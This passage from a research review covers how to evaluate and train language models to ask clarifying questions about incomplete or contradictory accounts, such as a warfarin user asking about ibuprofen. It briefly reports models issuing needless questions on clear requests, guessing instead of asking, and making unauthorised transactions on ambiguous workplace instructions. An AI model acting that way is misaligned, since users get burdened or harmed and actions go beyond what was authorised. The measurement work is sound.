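| Explicit revision | Adds "Sorry, I forgot, I do take warfarin" | Advises against ibuprofen and does not query the earlier statement |
| Harmless gap | Removes the word "left" | Same as for the clean twin |
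| Harmless discrepancy | Later calls the three weeks "nearly a month" | Same as for the clean twin |

The explicit revision, harmless gap and harmless discrepancy are controls. They identify a model that reacts to every change of wording or missing detail, even those that don't matter.

Each version differs from the clean twin in one respect, so a difference in the responses probably comes from that change. Adding text can itself affect the responses, so the clean twin should get a harmless sentence of similar length. The position of the added statement should also vary. He and colleagues could move theirs easily because GPT-4o had written each conflict as a separate pair of requirements. But in their main tests they always put it at the end, where a model could find it by checking the last sentence against the rest.

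Researchers can also work in the other direction, from a faulty question to clean ones. Su and Cardie used AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with a rewritten version for each meaning. Their 575 questions had 2,460 rewrites, about four each. This method keeps the faulty question as someone asked it, but finding enough real contradictions would be hard, as the failed search for UC-Bench showed.

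People then need to confirm that each change to an account alters the correct response. They should read the accounts without the intended labels and say what they would advise for each. If they would give the same advice for the faulty account and its clean twin, the fault is harmless and the pair belongs with the controls. The clean twins also need checking. The clean instructions in He et al. averaged 139 words and contained six kinds of requirement, so some of the recorded "false alarms" may have been real conflicts that the annotators overlooked.

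### Labelling what a reply does

He and colleagues gave each reply one of four labels: it ignored the conflict, acknowledged it and asked for clarification without carrying out the task, acknowledged it and resolved it, or did something else. None of these labels describes a reply that points out the conflict, gives safe provisional advice and asks a question, although that is often the best response to the warfarin case. Su and Cardie let their labels overlap, so a reply could count as both an answer and a clarifying question, but they had no label for disclosing a problem without asking about it.

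Separate yes-or-no labels for noticing, disclosing, asking and answering avoid both problems. Here is how they apply to the contradictory version of the knee account:

| Reply | Noticed | Disclosed | Asked | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, take ibuprofen with food." | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| "Are you taking warfarin at the moment?" | Probably | No | Yes | No |
| "Assuming you take warfarin, avoid ibuprofen." | Probably | No | No | Yes |
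| "You wrote that you take no regular medicines, but also that you took your warfarin. Avoid ibuprofen for now. Do you still take warfarin?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To judge whether the model noticed the conflict, researchers often need to read its written reasoning or, as in UC-Bench, ask it separately to classify the account. They can assign the other three labels from the reply alone, so this kind of test does not require a simulated user.

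### Measures for each behaviour

The basic measures for asking are the hit rate (the share of faulty accounts that prompt a question) and the false-alarm rate (the same share for clean accounts and controls). Researchers should report both, because a single accuracy figure can hide a strong bias. When Su and Cardie asked models whether questions were ambiguous, GPT-4 correctly classified about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. Most of the other models had the opposite bias.

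Twins also allow a stricter measure, the share of pairs in which the model questions the faulty account and leaves the clean one alone. A model with an 82% hit rate and a 28% false-alarm rate could succeed on 54% to 72% of pairs, depending on how many of its false alarms fall on the same pairs as its hits.

A hit should also count for less if the model asks about the wrong thing. Su and Cardie compared the reasons models and people gave for calling a question ambiguous. People often pointed to unclear scope, such as whether "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" meant a continent or a single battle. Models gave that reason much less often and more often mentioned several people or things sharing a name. A model can therefore recognize that a question is unclear but ask about the wrong part of it. A labeller can check whether the model asked a useful question much as CONTRA does, by comparing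 the advice that would follow from two plausible replies. The number of questions matters too, since a model that asks ten has a good chance of including the right one.

A reply counts as flagging a contradiction only if it correctly identifies both conflicting statements. A general warning about blood thinners fails because it identifies neither, and a reply that quotes the warfarin message but invents the other statement also fails. A flag is a false alarm if the account has no contradiction (a clean twin) or if the user explicitly revised the earlier statement.

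When a response relies on an assumption, graders should check whether the response states it, whether people who read the user's account find it reasonable given the harm if it is wrong, and whether the advice follows from it. "Assuming you take warfarin, ibuprofen is fine with food" passes the first two checks but fails the third. He et al. did a related check of which of two conflicting requirements a finished text obeyed. GPT-4o judged the texts and agreed with people in 90% of 100 cases.

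### How the share of faulty accounts changes the result

A model's questions can look well judged in a benchmark and mostly needless in ordinary use. If a share *p* of accounts contain a conflict, the hit rate is *h* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, then the share of the model's clarification requests that are warranted is

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the added prompt from He and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. If 5% of accounts contained a conflict, as in the earlier GPT-4o example, then out of every 1,000 accounts Sonnet would question 41 of the 50 with a conflict and 266 of the 950 without one. About 13% of its requests would be warranted, compared with 75% in a benchmark where half the accounts contain a conflict.

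The balance can even change which model looks better. The next table shows the same calculation for all four models that received the prompt, along with their F1 scores.

| Model | Warranted, 50% with a conflict | Warranted, 5% with a conflict | F1 at 50% | F1 at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 11% | 81% | 20% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 9% | 77% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% | 78% | 23% |
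| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 17% | 82% | 28% |

GPT-4o scores higher than Sonnet on F1 when half the accounts contain a conflict, but lower when 5% do. At the 5% rate, GPT-4o would catch seven more conflicts than Sonnet in 1,000 accounts and raise 114 more false alarms, or about 16 for each extra conflict caught. It is still the better choice if a missed conflict does more harm than 16 needless questions, which is plausible when the conflict is about warfarin but unlikely when it is about the length of an email.

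The 5% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often real accounts contain contradictions. The false-alarm rate might be lower for ordinary messages, which rarely have as many requirements as He and colleagues' instructions.

If 5% of accounts are faulty, Sonnet's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 28% to about 4% for half of its requests to be warranted. A hundred clean accounts are too few to measure a rate that low. With that many, a model with a true rate of 4% might by chance raise one false alarm or eight, making the estimated share of warranted requests 81% or 35%. A test set meant to predict everyday use therefore needs many more clean accounts than faulty ones.

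### Expert rubrics

Choosing the best response to a real medical or legal account often takes professional judgment, so some benchmarks have experts write the marking criteria. The best known is OpenAI's HealthBench. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and that a grader marks whether the response met it. Seeking context is one of the behaviours the criteria cover.

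The total score can hide a failure to ask, because points for other things make up for it. Suppose a rubric for the knee account offers 40 points, 8 of them for asking about warfarin. A reply that skips the question but earns every other point scores 80%. If the rubric also deducts 10 points for recommending ibuprofen without checking, the score falls to 55%. Penalties like this are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench criteria to grade Google's AI search summaries, and about 30% of the criteria it applied described content to avoid.

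ClinConsensus gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of its 30 criteria, but an answer can still pass without asking the one question that matters. Researchers who want to measure whether a model asks questions need to report the criteria for asking separately.

Physicians often disagree about whether a response meets those criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 cases, each pairing a response with one of 34 shared criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall. Of the seven groups of criteria, those about seeking context had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30.0%, and those about hedging had the lowest, at 19.2%.

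Missing information also made grading harder in general. For a subset of the conversations, other physicians had recorded whether there was any uncertainty and whether more information could reduce it:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in which graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could reduce, such as missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

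Graders thus agreed about medically uncertain cases as often as about clear ones, but disagreed about twice as often when the user had left something out or written unclearly. Incomplete accounts are therefore among the hardest to grade. More specific criteria, such as "asks whether the user takes a blood thinner" instead of "seeks enough context", might help, but probably not much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that value-laden wording in the criteria explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement, and that the type of uncertainty explained about 3%.

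Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, partly because 94% of the cases had only two graders. When two graders disagree, their split doesn't show whether one of them holds an unusual view. A new test set should have at least three graders per response and report how they split, so that readers can tell a model's clear mistake from a choice that a minority of experts supported.

### How far to trust LLM judges

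Researchers usually have an LLM judge apply the labels because reading thousands of replies takes people a long time. HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, 55% to 75% of the time in both cases. Its macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", is 0.709, while physicians score between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the theme. Macro-F1 is more informative than simple agreement here because a judge that always answered "met" would agree with 77% of the physicians' grades but have a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

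Simple agreement can also overstate how well a judge detects disclosure, since most models rarely disclose conflicts. He and colleagues labelled 400 replies by hand and found that GPT-4o's labels matched theirs 98% of the time. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro label replies and compared the two judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.746, usually considered substantial agreement. But in one sample of 100 Qwen replies, GPT-4o found no disclosures and Gemini found 11. The judges agreed on 89% of those replies, yet kappa for disclosure is 0 because GPT-4o gave every reply the same label.

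Judges' errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of real disclosures but also finds one in 5% of replies that have none. The measured rate is then

measured rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

A model that discloses conflicts 20% of the time would get a measured rate of 22%, but one that discloses them 2% of the time would get 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Researchers who know the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

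To learn those error rates, people have to label some replies themselves. A random sample may contain too few replies of a rare type. If a model discloses conflicts 2% of the time, 400 replies will include only about eight disclosures, which isn't enough to tell whether the judge catches 90% of them or 60%. It is better to label extra replies from the rare category and weight the results to match the full set.

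The judge's error rates can also differ between models. Suppose two models each disclose 30% of conflicts, one in a full paragraph and the other in a short clause. If the judge catches 95% of the paragraphs and 75% of the clauses, and makes no other errors, it will report disclosure rates of 28.5% and 22.5%. Human checks should therefore cover every model in the comparison. A second judge helps to find doubtful cases, but both may miss the same short clauses.

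### What developers report

Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, include related measures but little direct evidence about asking users for clarification. The health section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives overall scores for four versions of HealthBench but no separate score for seeking context. On the version built from the shared criteria, all five OpenAI models in the comparison scored between 95.1 and 95.6, too close to rank.

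OpenAI also adjusts these scores for length, which could affect how different responses to a gap score. On standard HealthBench, a response loses 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and gains the same amount for every 500 below. A 3,000-character reply that covers several possibilities would lose about 6 points, and a 200-character clarifying question would gain almost 11, regardless of which criteria they meet. OpenAI believes HealthBench is nearing the limit of what it can measure in the best models, and recommends its successor, HealthBench Professional, which tests tasks for clinicians. Clinicians probably leave out fewer important facts than patients do, so the new benchmark may be a weaker test of how models handle patients' accounts.

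OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome", but its results tables don't measure this. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) comes closer to measuring it. Physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to seek needed context less often than both older models and other physicians who had written answers to the same kinds of conversation. The text gives no rates. A count of failures to ask also leaves out needless questions, so it cannot show whether the model became better at choosing when to ask or just asked more.

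The Astra card measures what happens when a model acts on unclear instructions. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and similar-looking files, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests and GPT-6 Astra in 6.8%. Under the policy users get by default, which tells the models when to get the user's approval, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%. These rates count bad outcomes, so they do not show whether a model avoided one by asking, working out the right action or doing less.

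Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists HealthBench results and tests of honesty, but has no heading for clarifying questions or contradictory accounts. According to its summary, the model is less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or hallucinate inputs. Both failures are related to silent resolution, since a model may drop one of two conflicting requirements or invent a fact the user never gave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the older Claude Opus 4.6 lists "False premises" and "Ambiguous context evaluations" in its contents. False premises are not contradictions, and the tests of ambiguous context appear among those for harmful requests, so they probably concern unclear intentions more than missing facts.

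## Measuring what the response achieves over a conversation

A model can ask a good question and then ignore the answer. Suppose the man with the inflamed knee says nothing about his medicines. The model asks, he replies that he takes warfarin, and the model recommends ibuprofen anyway. If researchers scored only the first reply, they would count this as a success. They would also fail a model that advised against ibuprofen without asking, even though its advice happened to be right. To avoid both mistakes, they have to let the conversation finish and score the final advice.

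### Running the conversation to its end

1. Researchers prepare a faulty account and its complete version, as for a test of the first reply, and decide on the right answer. Here the man takes warfarin, so the right answer rules out ibuprofen.
2. A simulated user receives the complete version, with instructions to reveal a fact only if the tested model asks for it.
3. The tested model reads the faulty account and either asks or answers. The exchange continues until the model commits to an answer or reaches a limit on turns.
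4. Researchers compare the final answer with the right one.
5. They run the same model twice more, once on the complete account and once on the faulty account with no chance to ask. The difference between these two results is the most that asking could be expected to recover.

A single conversation can't show whether a model made a good decision or a lucky guess, so researchers should repeat the test with different facts behind the same account. If the man takes warfarin in half the runs and no medicines in the other half, a model that always rules out ibuprofen will be right only half the time. But if nearly all real users who give that account take no medicines, an even split exaggerates the value of asking.

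### Success, recovery, turns and regret

Task success is the share of conversations that end in the right answer. It depends partly on how hard the task is, so researchers also calculate how much of the lost performance the model recovers by asking:

share recovered = (success with questions − success without) / (success with the full account − success without)

In the LHAW tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 53 points when its instructions were incomplete and regained 31 by asking, so it recovered 58% of the loss. This percentage becomes unstable when the missing fact has little effect on success. If success falls only from 82% to 80%, a chance difference of one point looks like a recovery of half the loss.

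Neither score reflects the burden on the user, so researchers also count the turns or the amount of text.

Regret combines the result and the burden. It is the gap between a model's average result and that of the best policy for when to ask and when to answer. In the earlier painkiller example, asking about warfarin had an expected loss of 1 for the badly inflamed joint and guessing paracetamol had one of 16, so a model that guesses has a regret of 15. For ordinary pain, asking had an expected loss of 1 and guessing had one of 0.8, so a model that asks has a regret of 0.2. Regret averages over everything that might be true, so one lucky guess does little to lower it.

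### RegretBench

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a benchmark built around this idea. It contains 6,287 factual questions and 377 product searches, each with several possible meanings. For example, "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?" is ambiguous because more than one fort has that name. The researchers dropped questions with one dominant meaning, such as what Neymar is known for, since a sensible assistant would just answer them.

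For each conversation, the benchmark picks one meaning at random and hides it from the tested model. The model can ask up to five questions in its own words. Software matches each question to a feature that separates the meanings, such as the country or the year, and a simulated user replies. The score for a conversation is

reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model settles on the hidden meaning and 0 if it does not. A penalty grows with the number of tokens the model writes. The model also gets penalties if it asks a question that doesn't help separate the meanings, keeps asking after the meaning is clear, or never commits to an answer.

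Ta and colleagues then compare each model with a reference planner, a program that chooses questions using the benchmark's own list of meanings. Regret is the planner's reward minus the model's. Normalised regret divides this by the planner's advantage over the best immediate guess, so 0 means the model matched the planner and 1 means it did no better than that guess. The last column below is 1 minus normalised regret, which is the share of the planner's gain that the model achieved. The figures are for the factual questions.

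| Model | Success | Questions per conversation | Cost | Penalties | Reward | Share of the planner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 42% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 3% |

Over 100 conversations, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout would each find the right meaning about 80 times, but GPT-4.1 would ask about 120 questions and Scout about 214. GPT-4.1's reward is 0.79 − 0.11 − 0.02 = 0.66. Scout's is 0.80 − 0.22 − 0.14 = 0.44, barely better than that of a model that never asked anything. K2Think V2 succeeded 74% of the time, but it averaged four questions per conversation and wrote so much text that its reward was −4.24.

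These rankings depend on how much the benchmark deducts for questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right meaning about five percentage points more often than GPT-4.1, but its larger deductions cancelled out the advantage. If both types of deduction were halved, Gemini would lead by 0.75 to 0.73. The benchmark also treats all wrong answers alike, which would be a poor assumption for questions about painkillers, where some errors are more dangerous than others. Ta and colleagues accept that asking for extra confirmation may be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

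The planner is also a very demanding standard. Adding a model's reward to its regret gives the planner's average score, which is about 0.996 and close to perfect. Unlike the models, the planner has access to every possible meaning in advance, so the models could not avoid some regret. The shares are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how good any one of them is.

Product searches were harder. Of the three models tested on them, Llama 4 Maverick did best, with less than 1% of the planner's gain. Qwen 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast did worse than guessing immediately, mainly because they lost more by asking questions than they gained.

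### When the replies are vague or contradictory

Ta and colleagues repeated the test with two models and less helpful simulated users. With a cooperative user, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.07 questions per conversation and succeeded 71% of the time. With a user who sometimes gave conflicting replies, it asked 2.33 questions and succeeded 67% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick went from 1.63 questions to 2.47, and its success rate stayed at about 77%. Contradictory replies therefore increased the number of questions these models asked more than they reduced accuracy. For Qwen, asking questions brought no net gain over guessing. A small part of the fall in reward comes from the scoring itself, which also deducts points when the user's reply is uncertain or contradictory.

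*ClarifyMT-Bench* covers a wider range of difficult users, but it scores each decision to ask or answer instead of the final result. It contains 6,120 short dialogues, made by combining 1,020 unclear requests with six kinds of simulated user. The benchmark distinguishes five kinds of ambiguity:

- Linguistic ambiguity comes from the wording, as when "seal" could mean an animal or a stamp.
- Intent ambiguity concerns the user's aim, which may be vague or impossible, such as a summary of *War and Peace* that omits nothing.
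- Contextual ambiguity leaves open which person, place or time the user means.
- Epistemic ambiguity arises when the user assumes knowledge that the model lacks, or uses a standard such as "good" without defining it.
- Interactional ambiguity comes from the user's later replies, such as "It's urgent. No rush actually."

In principle, a model should stop asking once it has every fact it needs and none of them conflict. Under the benchmark's simpler rule, the model should answer if the user has replied precisely or refused to say more, and ask again if the reply was vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. The table shows how often five of the ten models made the right choice. The average covers all six kinds of user.

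| Model | Precise reply | Vague reply | Contradictory reply | Refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 85% | 89% | 39% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 95% | 92% | 36% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 96% | 97% | 15% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 82% | 82% | 41% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97% | 37% | 42% | 73% | 58% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's excellent results with contradictory users may come largely from a tendency to ask again. It also did so in about half the cases where the user had just given a precise answer, and in 85% of cases where the user had refused to answer. A model that always asked another question would average 67%, only five points below Gemini. The small Qwen model, by contrast, usually answers regardless of what the user has written.

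The scores are weaker evidence than they appear for the researchers' conclusion that models increasingly answer too early as a dialogue goes on. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 87.4% on the first turn and 50.6% on the second. The second figure equals the first multiplied by 57.9%, the model's average in the table. Most of the other models show nearly the same pattern. This suggests that a model got credit on the second turn only if it had been right on both turns. Scores would then fall even if the model's decisions got no worse.

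The rule about refusals is also too simple for risky questions. If a user won't say whether they take warfarin, the model should stop asking, but its answer has to be safe for someone who takes it.

### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user is useful only if models that do well with it also do well with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked this with 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The same AI agent handled the tasks for 451 people and for 31 simulated users. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

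The simulators made the agent's work easier by being polite and volunteering information. A person might open with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", whereas a simulator tends to supply a full name, email address, order number and date, so the agent gets little practice at noticing when such details are missing. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from a GPT-4o simulator.

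More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents holds.

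The scoring of the final result needs a similar check. The benchmark counts a task as a success if the company's database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this test to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. These people were playing a role and may have missed errors in the database, so neither measure is clearly right.

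The problem extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found large differences in behaviour. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards reducing these differences.

### The medical trial with the public

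The UK trial by Bean and colleagues is the clearest warning about simulated users in medicine. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The trial randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

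The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, and chose the right course of action about as often as they did.

The trouble arose partly because many participants left out symptoms, as the sample of 30 conversations showed. Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

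Participants then had trouble using what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants were only slightly better than the models at telling good suggestions from bad ones. A test that ends with the model's last message would not measure how well people use its suggestions.

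Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients, who held 300 conversations with the same models.

| Who described the scenario to the model | Relevant condition named | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model read it in full) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients were too successful, and not by a consistent amount, so they were barely useful for predicting which scenarios cause trouble. When simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing a course of action, real people scored only about 6 to 10 points higher, depending on the model. For naming conditions, simulated and real scores were unrelated. Simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose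 the right course of action or none did.

The chatbots in this trial date from 2024, and the participants were acting out symptoms they did not have. Newer models may ask better questions, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms differently. But the planning study by Tang and colleagues found a similar problem with newer models. Its human participants withheld a needed fact far more often than an ordinary simulated user did.

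*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the trial to argue that medical benchmarks skip a stage of consultation, because they start from a case someone has already organized, while patients bring problems that nobody has yet formulated. The paper calls this difference the "preformulation gap" and warns that a model can miss a danger sign before it reaches the stage that benchmarks test.

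### What questions achieve with real patients

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested chatbot interviews with people who had real symptoms. Users of the Fitbit health app described their symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation. One version let the user lead, as an ordinary chatbot does. Two covered the standard points of a medical history, and two chose their own questions. The researchers then checked whether any of the chatbot's five suggested diagnoses matched one the user had received from a health professional.

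All four versions that interviewed the user were more accurate than the one that let the user lead, by about 28% on average. The version that took a standard history reached 77.5% accuracy and the one that chose its questions freely reached 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit from a fixed list of points to cover.

This is stronger evidence for asking than any simulation, but roughly two thirds of the 40,000 or so people who enrolled never completed a conversation. The total does not show how many gave up because of the questions and how many never started. If long interviews drove away impatient users, the accuracy among those who stayed would not reflect that. The accuracy figures also cover only people who reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong.

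### When people welcome or ignore questions

People with a health worry often like being asked questions. Sayres and colleagues had ten people discuss their own symptoms with two chatbots, and eight preferred the one that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

The same team found that people easily overlook questions. In the next round, the chatbot gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one person in ten answered them directly. Some had not noticed the questions, and others took them as points to think about. The team therefore moved the answer to a separate column. If a model combines provisional advice with a question, users may likewise leave the question unanswered.

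When 130 people compared the questioning chatbot, with that layout, to ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, they rated the questioning one as more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use in future. People trying to find the cause of a symptom had longer conversations with it, averaging 5.0 turns against 3.3, but people with other health questions did not. In earlier interviews, some of those who preferred the ordinary chatbot felt their question did not need narrowing down. The two chatbots differed in both layout and behaviour, so the comparison does not show which difference led to the higher ratings.

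Being asked questions can also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half received a recommendation straight away, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within a week.

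| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing each recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Few people found the questions a burden, but after being asked them, people accepted more of the assistant's recommendations, including the mistaken ones. They were also more likely to accept a mistake about something the assistant had asked about (60%) than about something else (43%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once the assistant has asked about it and used the answer. But the recommendations that followed questions also matched people's stated preferences, which could itself have made people less critical. The participants also didn't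 have to live with the decision, and people might check advice about their own medicines more carefully.

A model could make a similar mistake with painkillers. It might ask whether the user prefers tablets or soluble paracetamol, then recommend the form they chose at a dose that is unsafe with the liver disease they mentioned earlier. Because the answer reflects their preference, the user may not check the rest of it. After asking a question, a model should therefore check its answer against the whole account, and researchers should test whether people notice when it hasn't.

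## Changing how a model responds

Developers can make a model ask questions more often by changing its prompt, but the prompt that He and colleagues tested also led models to question many instructions that contained no conflict. Developers can instead reward the model for good questions during training, or add a separate checker that looks for problems before the model replies. Both approaches have produced large gains on faulty accounts. However, several of these projects trained or tested models only on faulty accounts. Such training gives a model little chance to learn when a question is unnecessary, and such testing reveals little about whether it can tell.

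### Why ordinary training favours a guess

Developers often have people compare two replies to the same message, then train the model to write more replies like the preferred one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models seldom ask clarifying questions. A rater who sees only the next reply cannot tell how the conversation would go after a question, and may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much.

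Reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from a score for each, can have the same effect. Suppose a program gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while asking the user a question scores 0, so the model learns to guess however unsure it is.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a different scale, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable score *r* for "I don't know". If *p* is the chance of being right, a guess scores 2*p* − 1 on average, which is better than "I don't know" only when *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2. With *r* = 0, the model should guess if it is more than 50% sure. This discourages wild guesses, but "I don't know" ends the exchange, whereas asking the user a question could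 lead to the right answer.

### Rating a reply by the turns that follow

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose letting the rater answer the model's question, read its next reply, and then judge the whole exchange. In their experiments, they used simulated users with different meanings in mind instead of raters.

Suppose ten people with a sore knee send the same message asking whether they can take ibuprofen. Seven take no other medicines and three take warfarin. If the model says yes immediately, it is right for seven and scores 0.7. If it first asks about warfarin, and one of the three forgets to mention it, the model is right for nine and scores 0.9, so training favours asking. If none of the ten took warfarin, both replies would score 1, and the method breaks ties in favour of the direct answer to prevent needless questions. Like RegretBench, it treats all errors alike.

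This method produced modest gains in tests with three small models and short factual questions. The models' answers matched the ones users wanted 4–5% better than with rating single replies. The models also became about 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask a clarifying question.

Newer methods reward individual questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much better a second, fixed model predicts the right answer with the user's reply than without it. A model that never asks would learn nothing from this, so the method adds a bonus for asking only when the request is ambiguous.

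### Training on missing facts and false claims

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, a set of 800 questions adapted from existing tests of mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. In half of the questions, a language model removed details that the answer depends on or made them vague. In the other half, it kept every fact but added false claims, stated confidently, such as that the diabetes drug metformin works mainly by stimulating insulin. Each question has a checklist of the missing facts or false claims.

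The researchers trained two versions of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one on missing information and one on false claims, using separate questions from mathematics and medical exams. A larger model played the user and scored every turn:

| What the model does | Points |
|---|---|
| Answers before the last turn | −2 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the checklist | 0.8 |
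| Asks about all of it | 1 |
| Gives the right final answer | 1 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2 |

A model earns 2 points if it asks for all the missing information in one message and then answers correctly. It loses 2 points for answering immediately, even if its guess is right. It also earns credit for correcting false claims.

The next table shows the results on AskBench. "Settled" is the share of answers that came after the model had obtained every missing fact or corrected every false claim. "Needless" is the share of conversations in which the model asked another question after that point.

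| Model | Missing facts: right | Settled | Needless | False claims: right | Settled | Needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 33% | 21% | 0.3% | 44% | 19% | 0.8% |
| Trained on missing facts | 62% | 68% | 3% | 63% | 64% | 21% |
| Trained on false claims | 62% | 81% | 14% | 55% | 89% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 12% | 0% | 84% | 75% | 2.5% |

Training on missing facts nearly doubled the small model's accuracy on incomplete questions, and the model asked few needless questions. Training on false claims was less successful. The resulting model corrected more false claims than the other version, but it gave fewer right answers and asked needless questions in almost half of the conversations.

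The trained models also over-asked on clear requests when Zhao and colleagues tested them on IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks. The untrained model answered all the clear tasks directly, but the version trained on missing facts did so only 62.5% of the time and the other version 50%. The reported rates are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight clear tasks, and the size of the effect is uncertain. The cause is easier to identify, since every training question had something wrong with it and the models never earned a reward for answering a clear question straight away.

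*Abstain-R1* (2026) deals with a similar problem by mixing solvable and unsolvable questions. On a solvable question, "I don't know" scores −1, worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. On an unsolvable one, declining to answer earns 0.3, and the model must also identify the missing information to earn full marks. A developer training a model to ask questions could likewise add complete accounts to the training data and penalise the model for asking about them.

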